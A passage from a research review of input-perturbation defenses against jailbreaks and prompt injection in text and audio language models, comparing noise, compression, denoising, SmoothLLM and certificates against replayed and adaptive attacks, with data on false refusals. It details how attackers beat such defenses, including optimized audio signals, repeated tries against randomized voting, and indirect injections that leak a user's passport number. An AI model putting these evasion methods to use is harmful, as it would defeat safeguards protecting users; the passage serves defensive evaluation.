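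Djanibekov and colleagues measured what louder noise does to speech recognition. They replayed successful attacks on Qwen2-Audio, an open model, and had it transcribe ordinary speech and answer questions about sounds. Word error rate compares the number of wrong, missing and added words with the length of the correct transcript. The answer score runs from 1 to 10:

| Treatment | Attack success | Word errors, clear speech | Word errors, harder speech | Answer score |
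|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 6.77 |
| Noise, 5/255 | 2.4% | 7.3% | 21.3% | 5.96 |
| Noise, 15/255 | 1.4% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 5.47 |
| Noise, 25/255 | 4.1% | 27.9% | 58.1% | 5.25 |
| Denoising | 0.8% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 6.28 |

Even the mildest noise here, which is at least ten times as loud as the 60-decibel noise in SpeechGuard, nearly triples the errors on clear speech and quadruples them on harder speech. People with poor microphones or unfamiliar accents would therefore probably be affected most.

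Suppose someone asks aloud about the train that leaves at 9:40 and takes 75 minutes. The answer depends on four spoken words: "nine", "forty", "seventy" and "five". If errors were independent and equally likely for every word, the model would mishear at least one of the four in 10% of clear recordings without noise and 26% with the mildest noise. In harder recordings, the mildest noise would raise the share from 19% to 62%.

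Heavy noise may also look safer than it is. Djanibekov and colleagues judged safety by phrase matching, which they warn can count irrelevant or meaningless answers as safe. When a model gets more than a quarter of the words wrong even in clear speech, some of its "safe" answers are probably answers to a misheard question.

A vote over several noisy copies might repair some of the damage. Su, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose this for images and audio in *SmoothGuard*. Their system answers the original and nine noisy copies, sorts the ten answers into two groups by meaning, and returns the most typical answer from the larger group. Voting would help if the model misheard different words in different copies, but not if it heard "forty" as "fourteen" in most of them. They tested the system only on images, where it cut attack success on LLaVA-1.5 from 41% to 24%, and left audio to future work.

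ALMGuard, another 2025 defense, adds a designed signal instead of random noise. According to Feng and colleagues, it alters selected frequency bands to activate the model's own safety behavior while changing the meaning as little as possible. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) calls it a pioneering input defense.

### Compression and filtering

MP3 and AAC compression save space mainly by discarding detail that people can hardly hear, so an inaudible attack signal should be among the first things they remove.

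In practice, compression removes too little of the adversarial perturbation. Chen and colleagues tested their AudioJailbreak attack against MP3 compression, AAC compression and added white noise. When the attacker controlled the whole recording, all three lowered the attack's success rate, noise more than compression, but the rate stayed above 20% in every case on the more lenient of the paper's two measures.

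The defenses did worse when an honest user spoke first and the attacker played a sound immediately afterward. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time with all three transformations. The attacker's goal was much easier, though, because the model only had to repeat a fixed rude sentence instead of giving harmful instructions. Chen and colleagues also note that some recordings worked without any optimized signal. Those recordings presumably worked through their words, such as a spoken order to ignore previous instructions, and compression is supposed to preserve words.

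Compression only slightly reduces accuracy for honest users. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) reports that MP3 compression raised an older speech recognizer's error rate on clean recordings only from 8% to 9%. But it offered little protection. An attacker could still force almost exactly the transcript they had chosen by making the signal 11 decibels louder.

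A band-pass filter keeps the frequencies within a chosen range and removes the rest. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, tested one along with three other kinds of degradation. They had optimized short recordings that jailbreak the model SALMONN when a user types a harmful request alongside them. On average, nine of these recordings succeeded 30% of the time. The changes, in percentage points, were:

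| Degradation | Average change | Range across the nine recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Short silent gaps | −7.2 | −25.0 to +5.0 |
| Band-pass filter | +1.5 | −8.3 to +16.7 |
| Denoising | −9.4 | −28.3 to +5.0 |
| Playing through a speaker and re-recording | −17.2 | −43.3 to −6.7 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that degradation does not reliably stop these attacks. The average rise with the filter is small enough to be chance, but the filter clearly didn't help. A likely reason is that much of the attack signal lies in the same frequencies as speech, so a filter that lets speech through will tend to let the attack through too. Whisper transcribed one optimized piece of music as "I'm a bigot man!"

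Re-recording worked best, but an operator cannot play every incoming call through a loudspeaker. Attackers can also prepare for re-recording. Chen and colleagues added simulated room echoes while optimizing their attack signal, and in one indoor test this raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 100% when the signal was played over a loudspeaker.

Resampling changes the number of samples per second. Halving the sample rate discards the upper half of the frequencies, so it probably affects an attack much as a low-pass filter does. There seem to be no published tests of resampling as a jailbreak defense.

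### Denoising

Denoising performed best of the input transformations in SPIRIT. It cut attack success to 0.8% and harmed speech recognition less than even the mildest noise. But Djanibekov and colleagues found that it smooths away useful acoustic detail, and the answer score fell from 6.77 to 6.28.

In Gupta and colleagues' tests, denoising lowered attack success by less than a third on average. The type of attack may explain the difference. Djanibekov and colleagues tuned each signal to one spoken request, while Gupta and colleagues built recordings to work with many typed requests, so those recordings may depend less on exact values. Random noise alone also jailbroke SALMONN 8% of the time, so some attacks could still succeed even if a denoiser removed the whole attack signal.

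A learned denoiser could in principle do better. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) describes AudioPure, which adapts diffusion purification to sound waves, but its developers tested it on single-word commands. According to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), research on diffusion purification for audio has mostly concerned speech recognition. It therefore provides little evidence on jailbreaks, or on whether reconstruction might turn "forty" into "fourteen".

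Djanibekov and colleagues' preferred defense runs the model on both the original recording and a denoised copy, then replaces the activations most sensitive to the attack noise with those from the denoised copy. Replacing 5% of the activations in the language part of the model cut attack success to 3.7% and gave an answer score of 6.80, slightly above the undefended score.

However, the two numbers come from different systems. For the safety test, Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement activations from the original recording, before they had added the attack, which a real operator wouldn't have. For the usefulness test, they used a denoised copy, as an operator would have to. The practical version could therefore be less safe than the safety test suggests. The method also triples the computation, not counting the denoising.

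### When random changes cause the jailbreak

Attackers use many of the same transformations as defenders. Feng and colleagues took harmful spoken requests and made 20 versions of each by changing the speed or pitch, adding noise, echo or silence, or converting the file to another format. They counted the attack as successful if any version worked. Across ten open models, the success rate was 22.3%, compared with 7.1% for a single unaltered recording.

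In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the search more systematic. They started with 1,495 spoken jailbreaks and adjusted properties such as volume, pitch, speed and background noise. They used an optimizer to search for the combination that made the model's answer least like a refusal, within limits meant to preserve the request's meaning. They found that even small changes made leading models considerably less safe.

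A random change to a recording can help or hurt, depending on how the model would have responded without it. Noise tends to restore the refusal when the recording contains a finely tuned attack signal, because small changes to that signal can stop the model from complying. The model would probably have refused a plain harmful request anyway, so noise can only disturb that refusal. An operator who adds noise to every recording therefore restores some refusals and disturbs others.

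Models differ in how easily noise disturbs a refusal. In SpeechGuard, random noise led SpeechGPT to answer about one in five harmful questions it had refused without noise. Signals optimized on other models worked only 6% to 10% of the time. In SPIRIT, random noise alone never jailbroke Qwen2-Audio.

Repeated attempts inflate some of these numbers, as they did for typos in text. Peri and colleagues counted a question as jailbroken if any of three noisy copies worked. In Feng and colleagues' attack, if each version independently had a 1.25% chance of success, there would be a 22% chance that at least one of 20 succeeded. Neither group compared its results with the same number of attempts on the unaltered recording.

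### What a guard and a warning prompt cost

Feng and colleagues also measured how two other kinds of defense affect honest users, which gives a standard of comparison for noise and denoising. Neither is a perturbation. VoiceShield is a guard model that listens to the recording and blocks it if it seems harmful. The other defense is an instruction added to the model's system prompt, which tells it to be careful. The tests used spoken versions of the harmful and harmless halves of JailbreakBench, and the results, averaged over ten open models, are in percent:

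| | No defense | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |
| Success: plain harmful request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Success: text jailbreak read aloud | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Success: role-play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Success: request hidden among harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Success: 20 changes of voice or language | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Success: 20 changes to the sound | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |

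Both defenses raise false refusals by more percentage points than they lower the average success rate of the five attacks. VoiceShield raises false refusals by 13.6 points and lowers attack success by 8.0, while the defensive prompt raises false refusals by 29.0 and lowers attack success by 18.1. This is a serious drawback because most users are honest, although JailbreakBench's harmless requests are harder than everyday questions.

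VoiceShield gives almost no protection against attacks that repeatedly change the voice or language. These attacks vary the accent, emotion, age, gender and speed, but 86% of the versions are in a language other than English. VoiceShield may therefore be less effective against other languages than against unusual voices, and a test in English alone would help separate the two effects.

VoiceShield adds little delay, taking 0.14 seconds to check a recording, and the defensive prompt speeds up responses because it makes the answers shorter. Without a defense, 23 of the 200 harmful and harmless requests got an answer from all ten models. That number fell to 14 with VoiceShield and 2 with the defensive prompt.

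It is hard to say whether noise or denoising is the better choice. SpeechGuard and SPIRIT measure answer quality but not false refusals on borderline questions, and Feng and colleagues count refusals without checking the quality of the remaining answers. Running both defenses through Feng and colleagues' tests, and also scoring the answers, would allow a direct comparison.

### Certificates for audio

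There doesn't appear to be a published certificate against jailbreaks of audio-language models, but researchers have certified simpler audio systems. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, 2026) applied the Gaussian certificate to programs that recognize spoken keywords and everyday sounds. At their strongest noise setting, the keyword program gave the right label with a nonzero certified radius for 92% of one-second clips.

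Park and colleagues warn that a radius for audio means little without further detail. The same alteration matters less in a loud or long recording than in a quiet or short one, so they convert the radius R to decibels relative to the recording x:

$$20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|}{R}$$

A radius of 0.008 covers alterations at least 84 decibels weaker than the keyword clips, but only those at least 91 decibels weaker than the five-second clips of everyday sounds. The guarantee also depends on where the system adds the noise. Many programs first convert a recording into a table of how much energy it has at each pitch over time. If the system adds noise to that table, the guarantee covers changes to the table, which don't correspond to any simple limit on changes to the recording.

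This formula suggests that audio certificates could come closer to covering real attacks than image certificates do. For a six-second question sampled 16,000 times per second, with 10,000 noisy copies and noise 24 decibels below the speech (the loudest setting in SpeechGuard), the largest provable radius would cover any signal at least 64 decibels weaker than the speech. SpeechGuard's attacks on undefended models averaged 62 to 68 decibels below the speech, so the certificate could cover many of them. The corresponding image certificate was too small for its target attacks by a factor of more than 20.

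Reaching that radius would take 10,000 answers to each question, all with the same verdict. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* judged tens of thousands of runs per sentence infeasible for a large speech recognizer in 2021, and an audio-language model must also generate an answer on each run. The certificate would also cover only faint signals. The attack that defeated SpeechGuard's noise was only 10 decibels weaker than the speech, or about 500 times the certified radius.

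## Results when the attacker knows the defense

The noise defense in SpeechGuard stopped most attacks built for an undefended model, but on one model it failed against most of the attacks that Peri and colleagues optimized with the noise in place. Many tests of perturbation defenses don't include attacks optimized against the defense and only reuse jailbreaks built for undefended models.

### What a replay leaves out

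Replayed jailbreaks were not selected to survive the defense, so a GCG suffix that still works after the defense adds a few typos does so by luck. A low success rate on replayed jailbreaks shows only that few of them survive. An attacker who knows about the typos can search for the rare survivors or switch to another kind of jailbreak.

Chen and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by knowing about a perplexity filter in front of Llama 3. They ran the same search for the same number of steps with and without taking the filter into account. When the search considered only the model, 8% of the attacks got through. When it considered both the model and the filter, 88% did, and a longer search raised this to 99.3%. The same type of filter had looked nearly perfect against replayed GCG suffixes.

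Testing only with old attacks would have overstated Gemini 2.5's resistance to prompt injections. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind replayed a large set of attacks that had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0. Only 18% worked on Gemini 2.5, which had extra training against such attacks. But when they aimed new attacks at Gemini 2.5, the best one succeeded 54% of the time in one scenario and 95% in another.

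Defenses that stop existing attacks often seem to fail when the attacker knows the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections and beat most of them over 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. These results are a good reason to doubt any defense tested only by replaying existing attacks, though they don't measure perturbation defenses in particular.

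### SmoothLLM's own adaptive test

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against an attacker who knew about it. GCG needs gradients, which cannot be calculated through SmoothLLM's random character edits and vote. So they built a differentiable substitute that smooths over tokens instead of characters, ran GCG against it, and tried the resulting suffixes on the real SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes.

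This is weak evidence because the attack could have failed for several reasons. There may be no suffix that survives SmoothLLM's edits, or the search may have missed one. The stand-in may also have been too different from the real defense. Changing one character can split a word into several unfamiliar tokens, so a suffix that withstands token changes may still fail when a character changes.

A useful check in such tests is how often the new attacks beat the stand-in itself. If they usually fail there too, the search was too weak to reveal much. If they beat the stand-in but fail on the real system, the stand-in may have been a poor copy. That failure is strong evidence for the defense only if the stand-in was a close copy.

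### Attacks with full access

In a white-box test, the attacker has the model's weights and knows every detail of the defense. Chen and colleagues ran one on 50 AdvBench requests, with a suffix of 20 tokens against the randomized defenses. These are the percentages of requests that the defended models still refused:

| Defense | Random? | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
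| Three defenses that add text to the prompt | No | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| SmoothLLM | Yes | 62 | 68 | 64 |
| Random token replacement | Yes | 82 | 86 | 82 |
| Random masking | Yes | 86 | 88 | 80 |

Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that randomness works, because it can make an attack harder to find without removing it. A search improves by comparing candidate attacks and keeping the better ones. If the defense makes new random edits every time, a good candidate may fail on one try while a bad one succeeds by luck, so the search keeps the worse one.

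Each figure in the table is only an upper bound on the true robustness, because a failed search doesn't prove that no successful attack exists. For the deterministic defenses, the bound is about 0%, so their true robustness is also about 0%. For the randomized defenses, it could be anywhere from 0% to the number shown. The certificates don't narrow that range much, since they cover only a few tokens and the suffix had 20.

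Chen and colleagues expect the true figures to be low because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means. Their example is a suffix with instructions to refuse the request and explain why it is dangerous, which could make a detector classify the prompt as safe. I don't find the example convincing, since a model that followed the suffix would give a harmless answer. But the broader point still seems right, because 20 tokens leave room for many other changes.

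The same difficulty arose before chatbots, in defenses for classifiers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examined such defenses, calls randomized defenses "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and finds that adding randomness rarely helps unless the defense uses it in a principled way.

The SmoothLLM row also casts doubt on the stand-in test. Between 32% and 38% of these attacks got past SmoothLLM, compared with under 1% for GCG in Robey and colleagues' best results. The two experiments used different settings and different versions of Vicuna. Chen and colleagues also judged answers by looking for refusal phrases, so some of their successes may be confused replies to garbled prompts. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the stand-in missed attacks a better search can find.

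### PAIR against the defended models

Lin and colleagues tested Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing and several other defenses by running PAIR directly against each defended model. PAIR needs only the model's answers, so random edits don't stop it from running. The table gives its success rates in percent, with the rates for replayed PAIR prompts on Vicuna for comparison:

| Defense | Vicuna, replayed | Vicuna, direct | Llama 2, direct | Qwen2.5, direct | GPT-3.5, direct |
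|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 96 | 98 | 12 | 32 | 46 |
| SmoothLLM | 52 | 60 | 8 | 28 | 40 |
| SemanticSmooth, random choice | 42 | 48 | 8 | 26 | 34 |
| SemanticSmooth, learned policy | 22 | 28 | 4 | 16 | 22 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, random choice | 36 | 40 | 4 | 24 | 30 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, learned policy | 20 | 22 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| Erase-and-check | 6 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

Without a defense, PAIR succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, 12% on Llama 2, 32% on Qwen2.5 and 56% on GPT-3.5. SmoothLLM stopped fewer than two in five of the attacks on Vicuna and one in eight on Qwen2.5.

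Erase-and-check did best, even though its certificate doesn't cover fluent jailbreaks. It checks many shortened versions of each prompt, which gives it many chances to catch a pretext, but it also lowered Vicuna's usefulness more than any other defense in these tests.

Aiming PAIR at the defense raised the attack's success rate in 20 of the 28 combinations of model and defense, but never by more than eight percentage points. All the rates are even percentages, which suggests 50 requests per test, so eight points would be four requests. These small increases are mildly reassuring, but Lin and colleagues ran an ordinary attack against a new target without redesigning it for each defense. PAIR also makes few queries, so it has few chances to adapt. Even such a simple test can expose a weak defense, as Liu and colleagues found with IBProtector.

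Lin and colleagues excluded white-box attacks because, they argued, these attacks work only against differentiable defenses. That seems too restrictive, since Chen and colleagues' attack did not need a differentiable defense. An attacker with the model's weights might do considerably better than the table suggests.

### Trying a hundred times

An attacker can also send the same prompt again. If a randomized defense makes fresh edits each time and fails on 2% of independent tries, the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries is

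$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

An attacker who knows nothing about the defense has an even chance of success after about 34 tries. One harmful answer is usually enough, so the 98 or so refusals in every 100 tries hardly matter.

This calculation applies when every attack prompt has a 2% chance of succeeding on each try. If the 2% is only an average, because one prompt in 50 always works and the others never do, repeating a prompt does not improve the attacker's chance of success.

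A majority vote makes repetition much harder for attacks that rarely survive the edits. The table shows the chance of at least one success for a defense that answers a single altered copy and for one that takes a vote over ten, where the attack must survive in at least six:

| Chance that one copy lets the attack through | Single copy, 100 tries | Vote, 1 try | Vote, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
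| 5% | 99.4% | 0.0003% | 0.03% |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 0.015% | 1.5% |
| 20% | Almost 100% | 0.64% | 47% |
| 30% | Almost 100% | 4.7% | 99% |

The last row is worrying because an attack that survives 30% of the edits would look almost harmless in an ordinary test, with a success rate under 5%, but would almost certainly succeed within 100 tries. An attacker who can keep trying therefore doesn't need a jailbreak that usually wins the vote.

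Undefended models have the same problem, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests from AdvBench to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. A judge model rated none of the answers harmful when they sent each request once, but it rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests when they sent each 100 times.

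The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, it will flag at least one of 100 safe answers about 63% of the time. In the same experiment, the success rate was 100% by phrase matching but about 42% by one researcher's informal reading. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unaltered request as many tries as the attack and reporting how the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of tries.

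### Fixed randomness and limits on attempts

An operator can apply the same random edits each time a given prompt arrives. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this on image classifiers in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. When the noise was fresh each time, randomized smoothing made more mistakes as the attacker resubmitted the same image, even with 100 noisy copies per vote. Fixing the noise removed this effect.

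Once the vote included about five copies, an optimized attack worked equally well against smoothing with fixed noise and smoothing with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from averaging over several nearby inputs, and that unpredictability adds nothing. DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, is a partial exception. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern, but alternating between three fixed patterns matched the fresh-noise result. Some of the gap between 88% and 67% may exist only because fresh noise hindered the search for an attack.

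For a chatbot, fixed edits would stop only attacks that repeat the exact same prompt. If the edits depend on the prompt's wording, adding a comma produces new edits and gives the attacker another 2% chance. If the edits are the same for every prompt, an attacker who works out the pattern can design around it. The operator would also have to remove the randomness in the model's choice of words, or each repetition would still get a new answer. Honest users would be worse off too, because if an unlucky set of edits caused a refusal, sending the same prompt again would get the same refusal every time.

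Limiting the number of attempts works whether or not the edits are fixed. With a 2% failure rate, allowing 20 tries instead of 100 cuts the attacker's chance of success from 87% to 33%. An attacker with five accounts can still make 100 tries, so the limit helps only if accounts are hard to obtain or the operator can connect them.

A prompt injection contest gives some idea of how many tries real attackers need. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89 earlier submissions against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as judge. With a limit of 20 submissions a day, that many tries would take about four days and 25 days. The numbers varied enormously between teams, so a limit that delays the average attacker by weeks would still let some through on the first day. Neither detector was a perturbation defense.

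### Tests by outside teams

Few independent evaluations include perturbation defenses, and the ones that do are discouraging. Shi and colleagues tested paraphrasing as one of eight defenses for Gemini 2.0. Their attacks hid instructions in retrieved text to make the model leak a user's passport number, and another model paraphrased that text before Gemini read it. These are the success rates in percent for the best example of each attack:

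| Attack | No defense | Paraphrasing, replayed | Paraphrasing, aimed at the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (fluent text) | 100 | 77.4 | 95.2 |
| Actor Critic (fluent text) | 96.8 | 53.0 | 31.2 |
| Beam Search (adds random tokens) | 98.6 | 17.6 | 4.8 |

Paraphrasing broke most of the attacks that relied on random tokens, much as it breaks GCG. It did almost nothing against TAP once the attacker accounted for the paraphrasing.

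The other two attacks did worse when aimed at the defense than when replayed. Knowing about a defense can't make an attacker weaker, since the attacker could always use the old attack. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave the search a poor signal, the same problem Chen and colleagues describe for randomized defenses. An operator should therefore look at the highest number across both kinds of test, here 95.2%. An adaptive test using only Beam Search would have given 4.8%.

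*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tests SemanticSmooth on vision-language models against jailbreaks that encode the harmful request. At least one of several attacks succeeded on 81% of requests when SemanticSmooth used five summarized copies and on 83% when it used ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. SemanticSmooth stopped one attack almost completely, and it refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the undefended model.

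The attacks in this test weren't designed around SemanticSmooth, but any attacker can choose the best one for each request. If five attacks each worked on 30% of requests, independently of one another, an attacker who chose this way would succeed on 83% of requests, while the average success rate of the five attacks would still be 30%. This version of SemanticSmooth only summarized prompts, so the learned policy might have done better.

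### Less access and more layers

One reply to these results, made by Chen and colleagues, is that real attackers usually know less than a white-box attacker, so a defense that scores 0% in their test may still be useful in practice. This is a fair point about closed models, whose weights outsiders don't have. But limited access protects mainly against optimized suffixes. PAIR and TAP don't need the weights, and perturbation defenses handle these fluent attacks worst.

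Rate limits are less effective when the model's weights are public. Anyone can download the weights and run the model without the defense, or practice on a private copy, where the limits don't apply, before attacking the operator's service.

The other reply is that a defense can be one layer among several. If two layers each let 10% of attacks through and their failures are independent, only 1% get past both. But an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that beat both layers, and if the same attacks beat both, the second layer adds nothing.

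Shi and colleagues provide some evidence that combining defenses improves protection. In their calendar scenario, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 when the model's extra training was the only defense. Adding a written warning not to reveal private information cut this to 6.2%. The warning had already held TAP to 10.8% on the older model, so most of the protection came from the warning and the rest from the training. Neither defense alters the input, and the warning would hinder a user who wants the model to share a passport number with a travel agent.

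There is less evidence for combinations that include a perturbation defense. *Blind, Not Weak* reports that combining SemanticSmooth with a defense that recovers the encoded request and checks it again lowered attack success more than any other setup tested, but not enough to make the system fit for deployment.

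## Measured losses on ordinary requests

An input-perturbation defense can make a model answer an honest user's question badly because the text was altered, or refuse a harmless request. It also makes the answer take longer and use more computation. Because many of these defenses edit the input at random, the same question can get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on another. Most published comparisons give one accuracy score, which doesn't separate bad answers from refusals and leaves out delay, computation and inconsistency.

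Other kinds of defenses can also reduce usefulness. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025) tested a range of mainstream jailbreak defenses and found that usefulness fell by as much as 29%.

### Seven defenses on four models

The broadest comparison comes from Lin and colleagues, who ran the 541 InstructionFollowing prompts through seven defenses. The table shows accuracy on those prompts beside the success rate of replayed AutoDAN-Turbo attacks, which most of the defenses found harder to stop than GCG or PAIR. All figures are percentages:

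| Defense | Vicuna: accuracy | Vicuna: attacks | Llama 2: accuracy | Llama 2: attacks | Qwen2.5: accuracy | Qwen2.5: attacks | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-3.5: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 80 | 36.6 | 31 | 61.6 | 60 | 63.2 | 64 |
| Perplexity filter | 37.7 | 80 | 36.2 | 31 | 61.0 | 60 | 62.5 | 64 |
| Erase-and-check | 19.3 | 37 | 17.2 | 14 | 34.4 | 34 | 47.2 | 40 |
| SmoothLLM | 19.8 | 52 | 17.0 | 24 | 31.3 | 53 | 44.0 | 56 |
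| SemanticSmooth, random choice | 25.2 | 56 | 21.3 | 16 | 42.5 | 52 | 52.2 | 56 |
| SemanticSmooth, learned policy | 35.4 | 44 | 30.9 | 6 | 56.2 | 46 | 58.7 | 38 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, random choice | 30.5 | 51 | 28.7 | 6 | 52.4 | 52 | 56.4 | 49 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, learned policy | 36.7 | 38 | 33.6 | 1 | 58.0 | 38 | 61.2 | 31 |

SmoothLLM roughly halves accuracy on the three open models and lowers it by 30% on GPT-3.5. On Qwen2.5, it reduces attack success only from 60% to 53%. SemanticSmooth with its learned policy preserves more accuracy and stops more attacks than SmoothLLM on all four models. Erase-and-check stops more attacks than SmoothLLM with a similar loss of accuracy. The perplexity filter lowers accuracy by less than a point, but it has no effect on these fluent attacks.

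Disrupt-and-Rectify's policy keeps the most accuracy of any defense that stops AutoDAN-Turbo attacks. It leads SemanticSmooth's policy by 1.3 to 2.7 points. With 541 prompts, chance alone can easily move a score by two points, but the lead appears on all four models. Both policies may have had an advantage over the other defenses, because Ji and colleagues trained theirs partly on other InstructionFollowing prompts and Lin and colleagues say they followed the same approach.

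### Why estimates of SmoothLLM's cost differ so much

Robey and colleagues report a much smaller loss. On PIQA, a test of common sense about everyday physical tasks, Llama 2 fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. On InstructionFollowing, the variant that answers the original prompt lost nothing. These are some of the published results for Llama 2, in percent:

| Source | Test | Edits | Copies | No defense | SmoothLLM |
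|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | PIQA | 5%, patch | 20 | 76.7 | 70.3 |
| Robey and colleagues | PIQA | 5%, swap | 10 | 76.7 | 62.1 |
| Robey and colleagues | PIQA | 5%, swap | 2 | 76.7 | 55.1 |
| Robey and colleagues | OpenBookQA | 5%, swap | 10 | 33.8 | 23.2 |
| Ji and colleagues | AlpacaEval | 10%, swap | 10 | 90.4 | 67.9 |
| Ji and colleagues | InstructionFollowing | 10%, patch | 10 | 44.7 | 25.8 |
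| Ji and colleagues | InstructionFollowing | 10%, swap | 10 | 44.7 | 14.3 |
| Lin and colleagues | InstructionFollowing | not given | not given | 36.6 | 17.0 |

The 70.3% is the best PIQA result at a 5% edit rate, partly because a patch concentrates the damage in one place. Changing 10% of the characters in the 60-character question about the train means changing six. Swaps would alter at least one of the five digits in about 42% of copies, while a patch would do so in about 29%.

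PIQA also makes losses look small because each question has only two options, so guessing scores 50%. Llama 2 scores 26.7 points above guessing without a defense, but only 12.1 points above it with swaps and ten copies. That is a loss of just over half its margin over guessing, close to the loss Lin and colleagues found on InstructionFollowing.

The other two question sets have the same problem. OpenBookQA questions have four options, so a score of 23.2% is no better than guessing. On ToxiGen, which asks whether a statement is toxic, Llama 2 scored 51.6% without any defense, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Robey and colleagues point out that the defended and undefended scores are particularly close on these two tests, but scores near the guessing level cannot fall much further.

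With swaps at 5%, Llama 2's PIQA score under SmoothLLM rose from 55.1% with two copies to 64.3% with 20. This is surprising because SmoothLLM's vote is only on harm, so more copies shouldn't improve the answers. Robey and colleagues attribute the rise to a better estimate of the majority vote, which suggests that the copies in this test voted on the answer itself. That is easy with two listed options, but a chatbot's answers don't come from a list. If this reading is right, the two-copy score, only 5.1 points above guessing, is the best guide to what a chat user would get, because a vote between two copies is no more accurate than one copy.

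The variant that answers the original prompt helps to separate losses caused by bad answers from losses caused by refusals. It recovered all of the accuracy that SmoothLLM lost on InstructionFollowing. Answering the original prompt would not have helped if false refusals had caused much of that loss, so almost all of it must come from damaged prompts.

Lin and colleagues don't give the edit rate, edit type or number of copies behind their SmoothLLM scores. On Llama 2, their version keeps 46% of the undefended accuracy. At a 10% edit rate, Ji and colleagues' versions keep 32% with swaps, 52% with inserts and 58% with patches, so 46% is within the range expected at a similar edit rate. The two groups' undefended scores differ by eight points on the same model and test, perhaps because Ji and colleagues used the test's more lenient scoring rule, so comparing the share of accuracy kept is safer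 than comparing points.

Cheng and colleagues report a fall from 96.5% to 74.3% on Llama 3, but it is less clear what these figures measure. The 96.5% is too high to match their MMLU scores and may instead be the share of harmless requests that the system answers.

The amount of noise is also unclear. Cheng and colleagues matched it to the share of tokens their own method keeps, which is 70% at the setting they recommend. They may have changed 30% of the characters, several times the rate in the other tests, or about 8%, which would damage 30% of tokens if each is four or five characters long.

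### False refusals

Ji and colleagues measured how often erase-and-check wrongly flagged harmless prompts. For comparison, they also ran the same kind of filter once on the whole prompt, without erasing anything. The rates are in percent:

| Model | Test | Filter alone | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | InstructionFollowing | 20.7 | 25.2 |
| Llama 2 | AlpacaEval | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | InstructionFollowing | 2.2 | 3.1 |
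| GPT-3.5 | AlpacaEval | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The filter causes most of these false refusals, and the 20 shortened prompts add only a few points. Llama 2 made far fewer false refusals in Kumar and colleagues' tests, which used easier prompts and told the filter to pass short, incomplete requests. An operator could probably lower Llama 2's rate considerably by rewording the filter's instructions.

False refusals don't fully explain erase-and-check's low accuracy scores. If the filter accepts a prompt, the model should receive it unchanged, so false refusals should be the only loss. On GPT-3.5, a false refusal rate of 3.1% could lower InstructionFollowing accuracy from 60.8% to 57.7% at worst, but Ji and colleagues report 48.1%. On Vicuna, a rate of 17.5% could lower it from 46.8% to 29.3% at worst, but they report 22.9%. Perhaps the experiments passed a shortened prompt to the model, or used different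 settings for the two measurements. Lin and colleagues' scores for erase-and-check are similarly low and may have the same cause, so the defense may reduce usefulness less than either paper suggests.

The operator of a perplexity filter chooses its false refusal rate. Cheng and colleagues set their filter to reject any prompt above the 95th percentile for harmless text, so by design it refuses one harmless prompt in 20. Accuracy on benign requests fell by 5.3 points in their tests and by less than one point in Lin and colleagues' tests.

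General instructions are a lenient test because few of them sound dangerous. *OR-Bench* (2024) collects harmless prompts that seem harmful. Its examples include a shopkeeper asking about common shoplifting methods to look out for and, from an earlier test called XSTest, a question about Harry Potter's criminal history.

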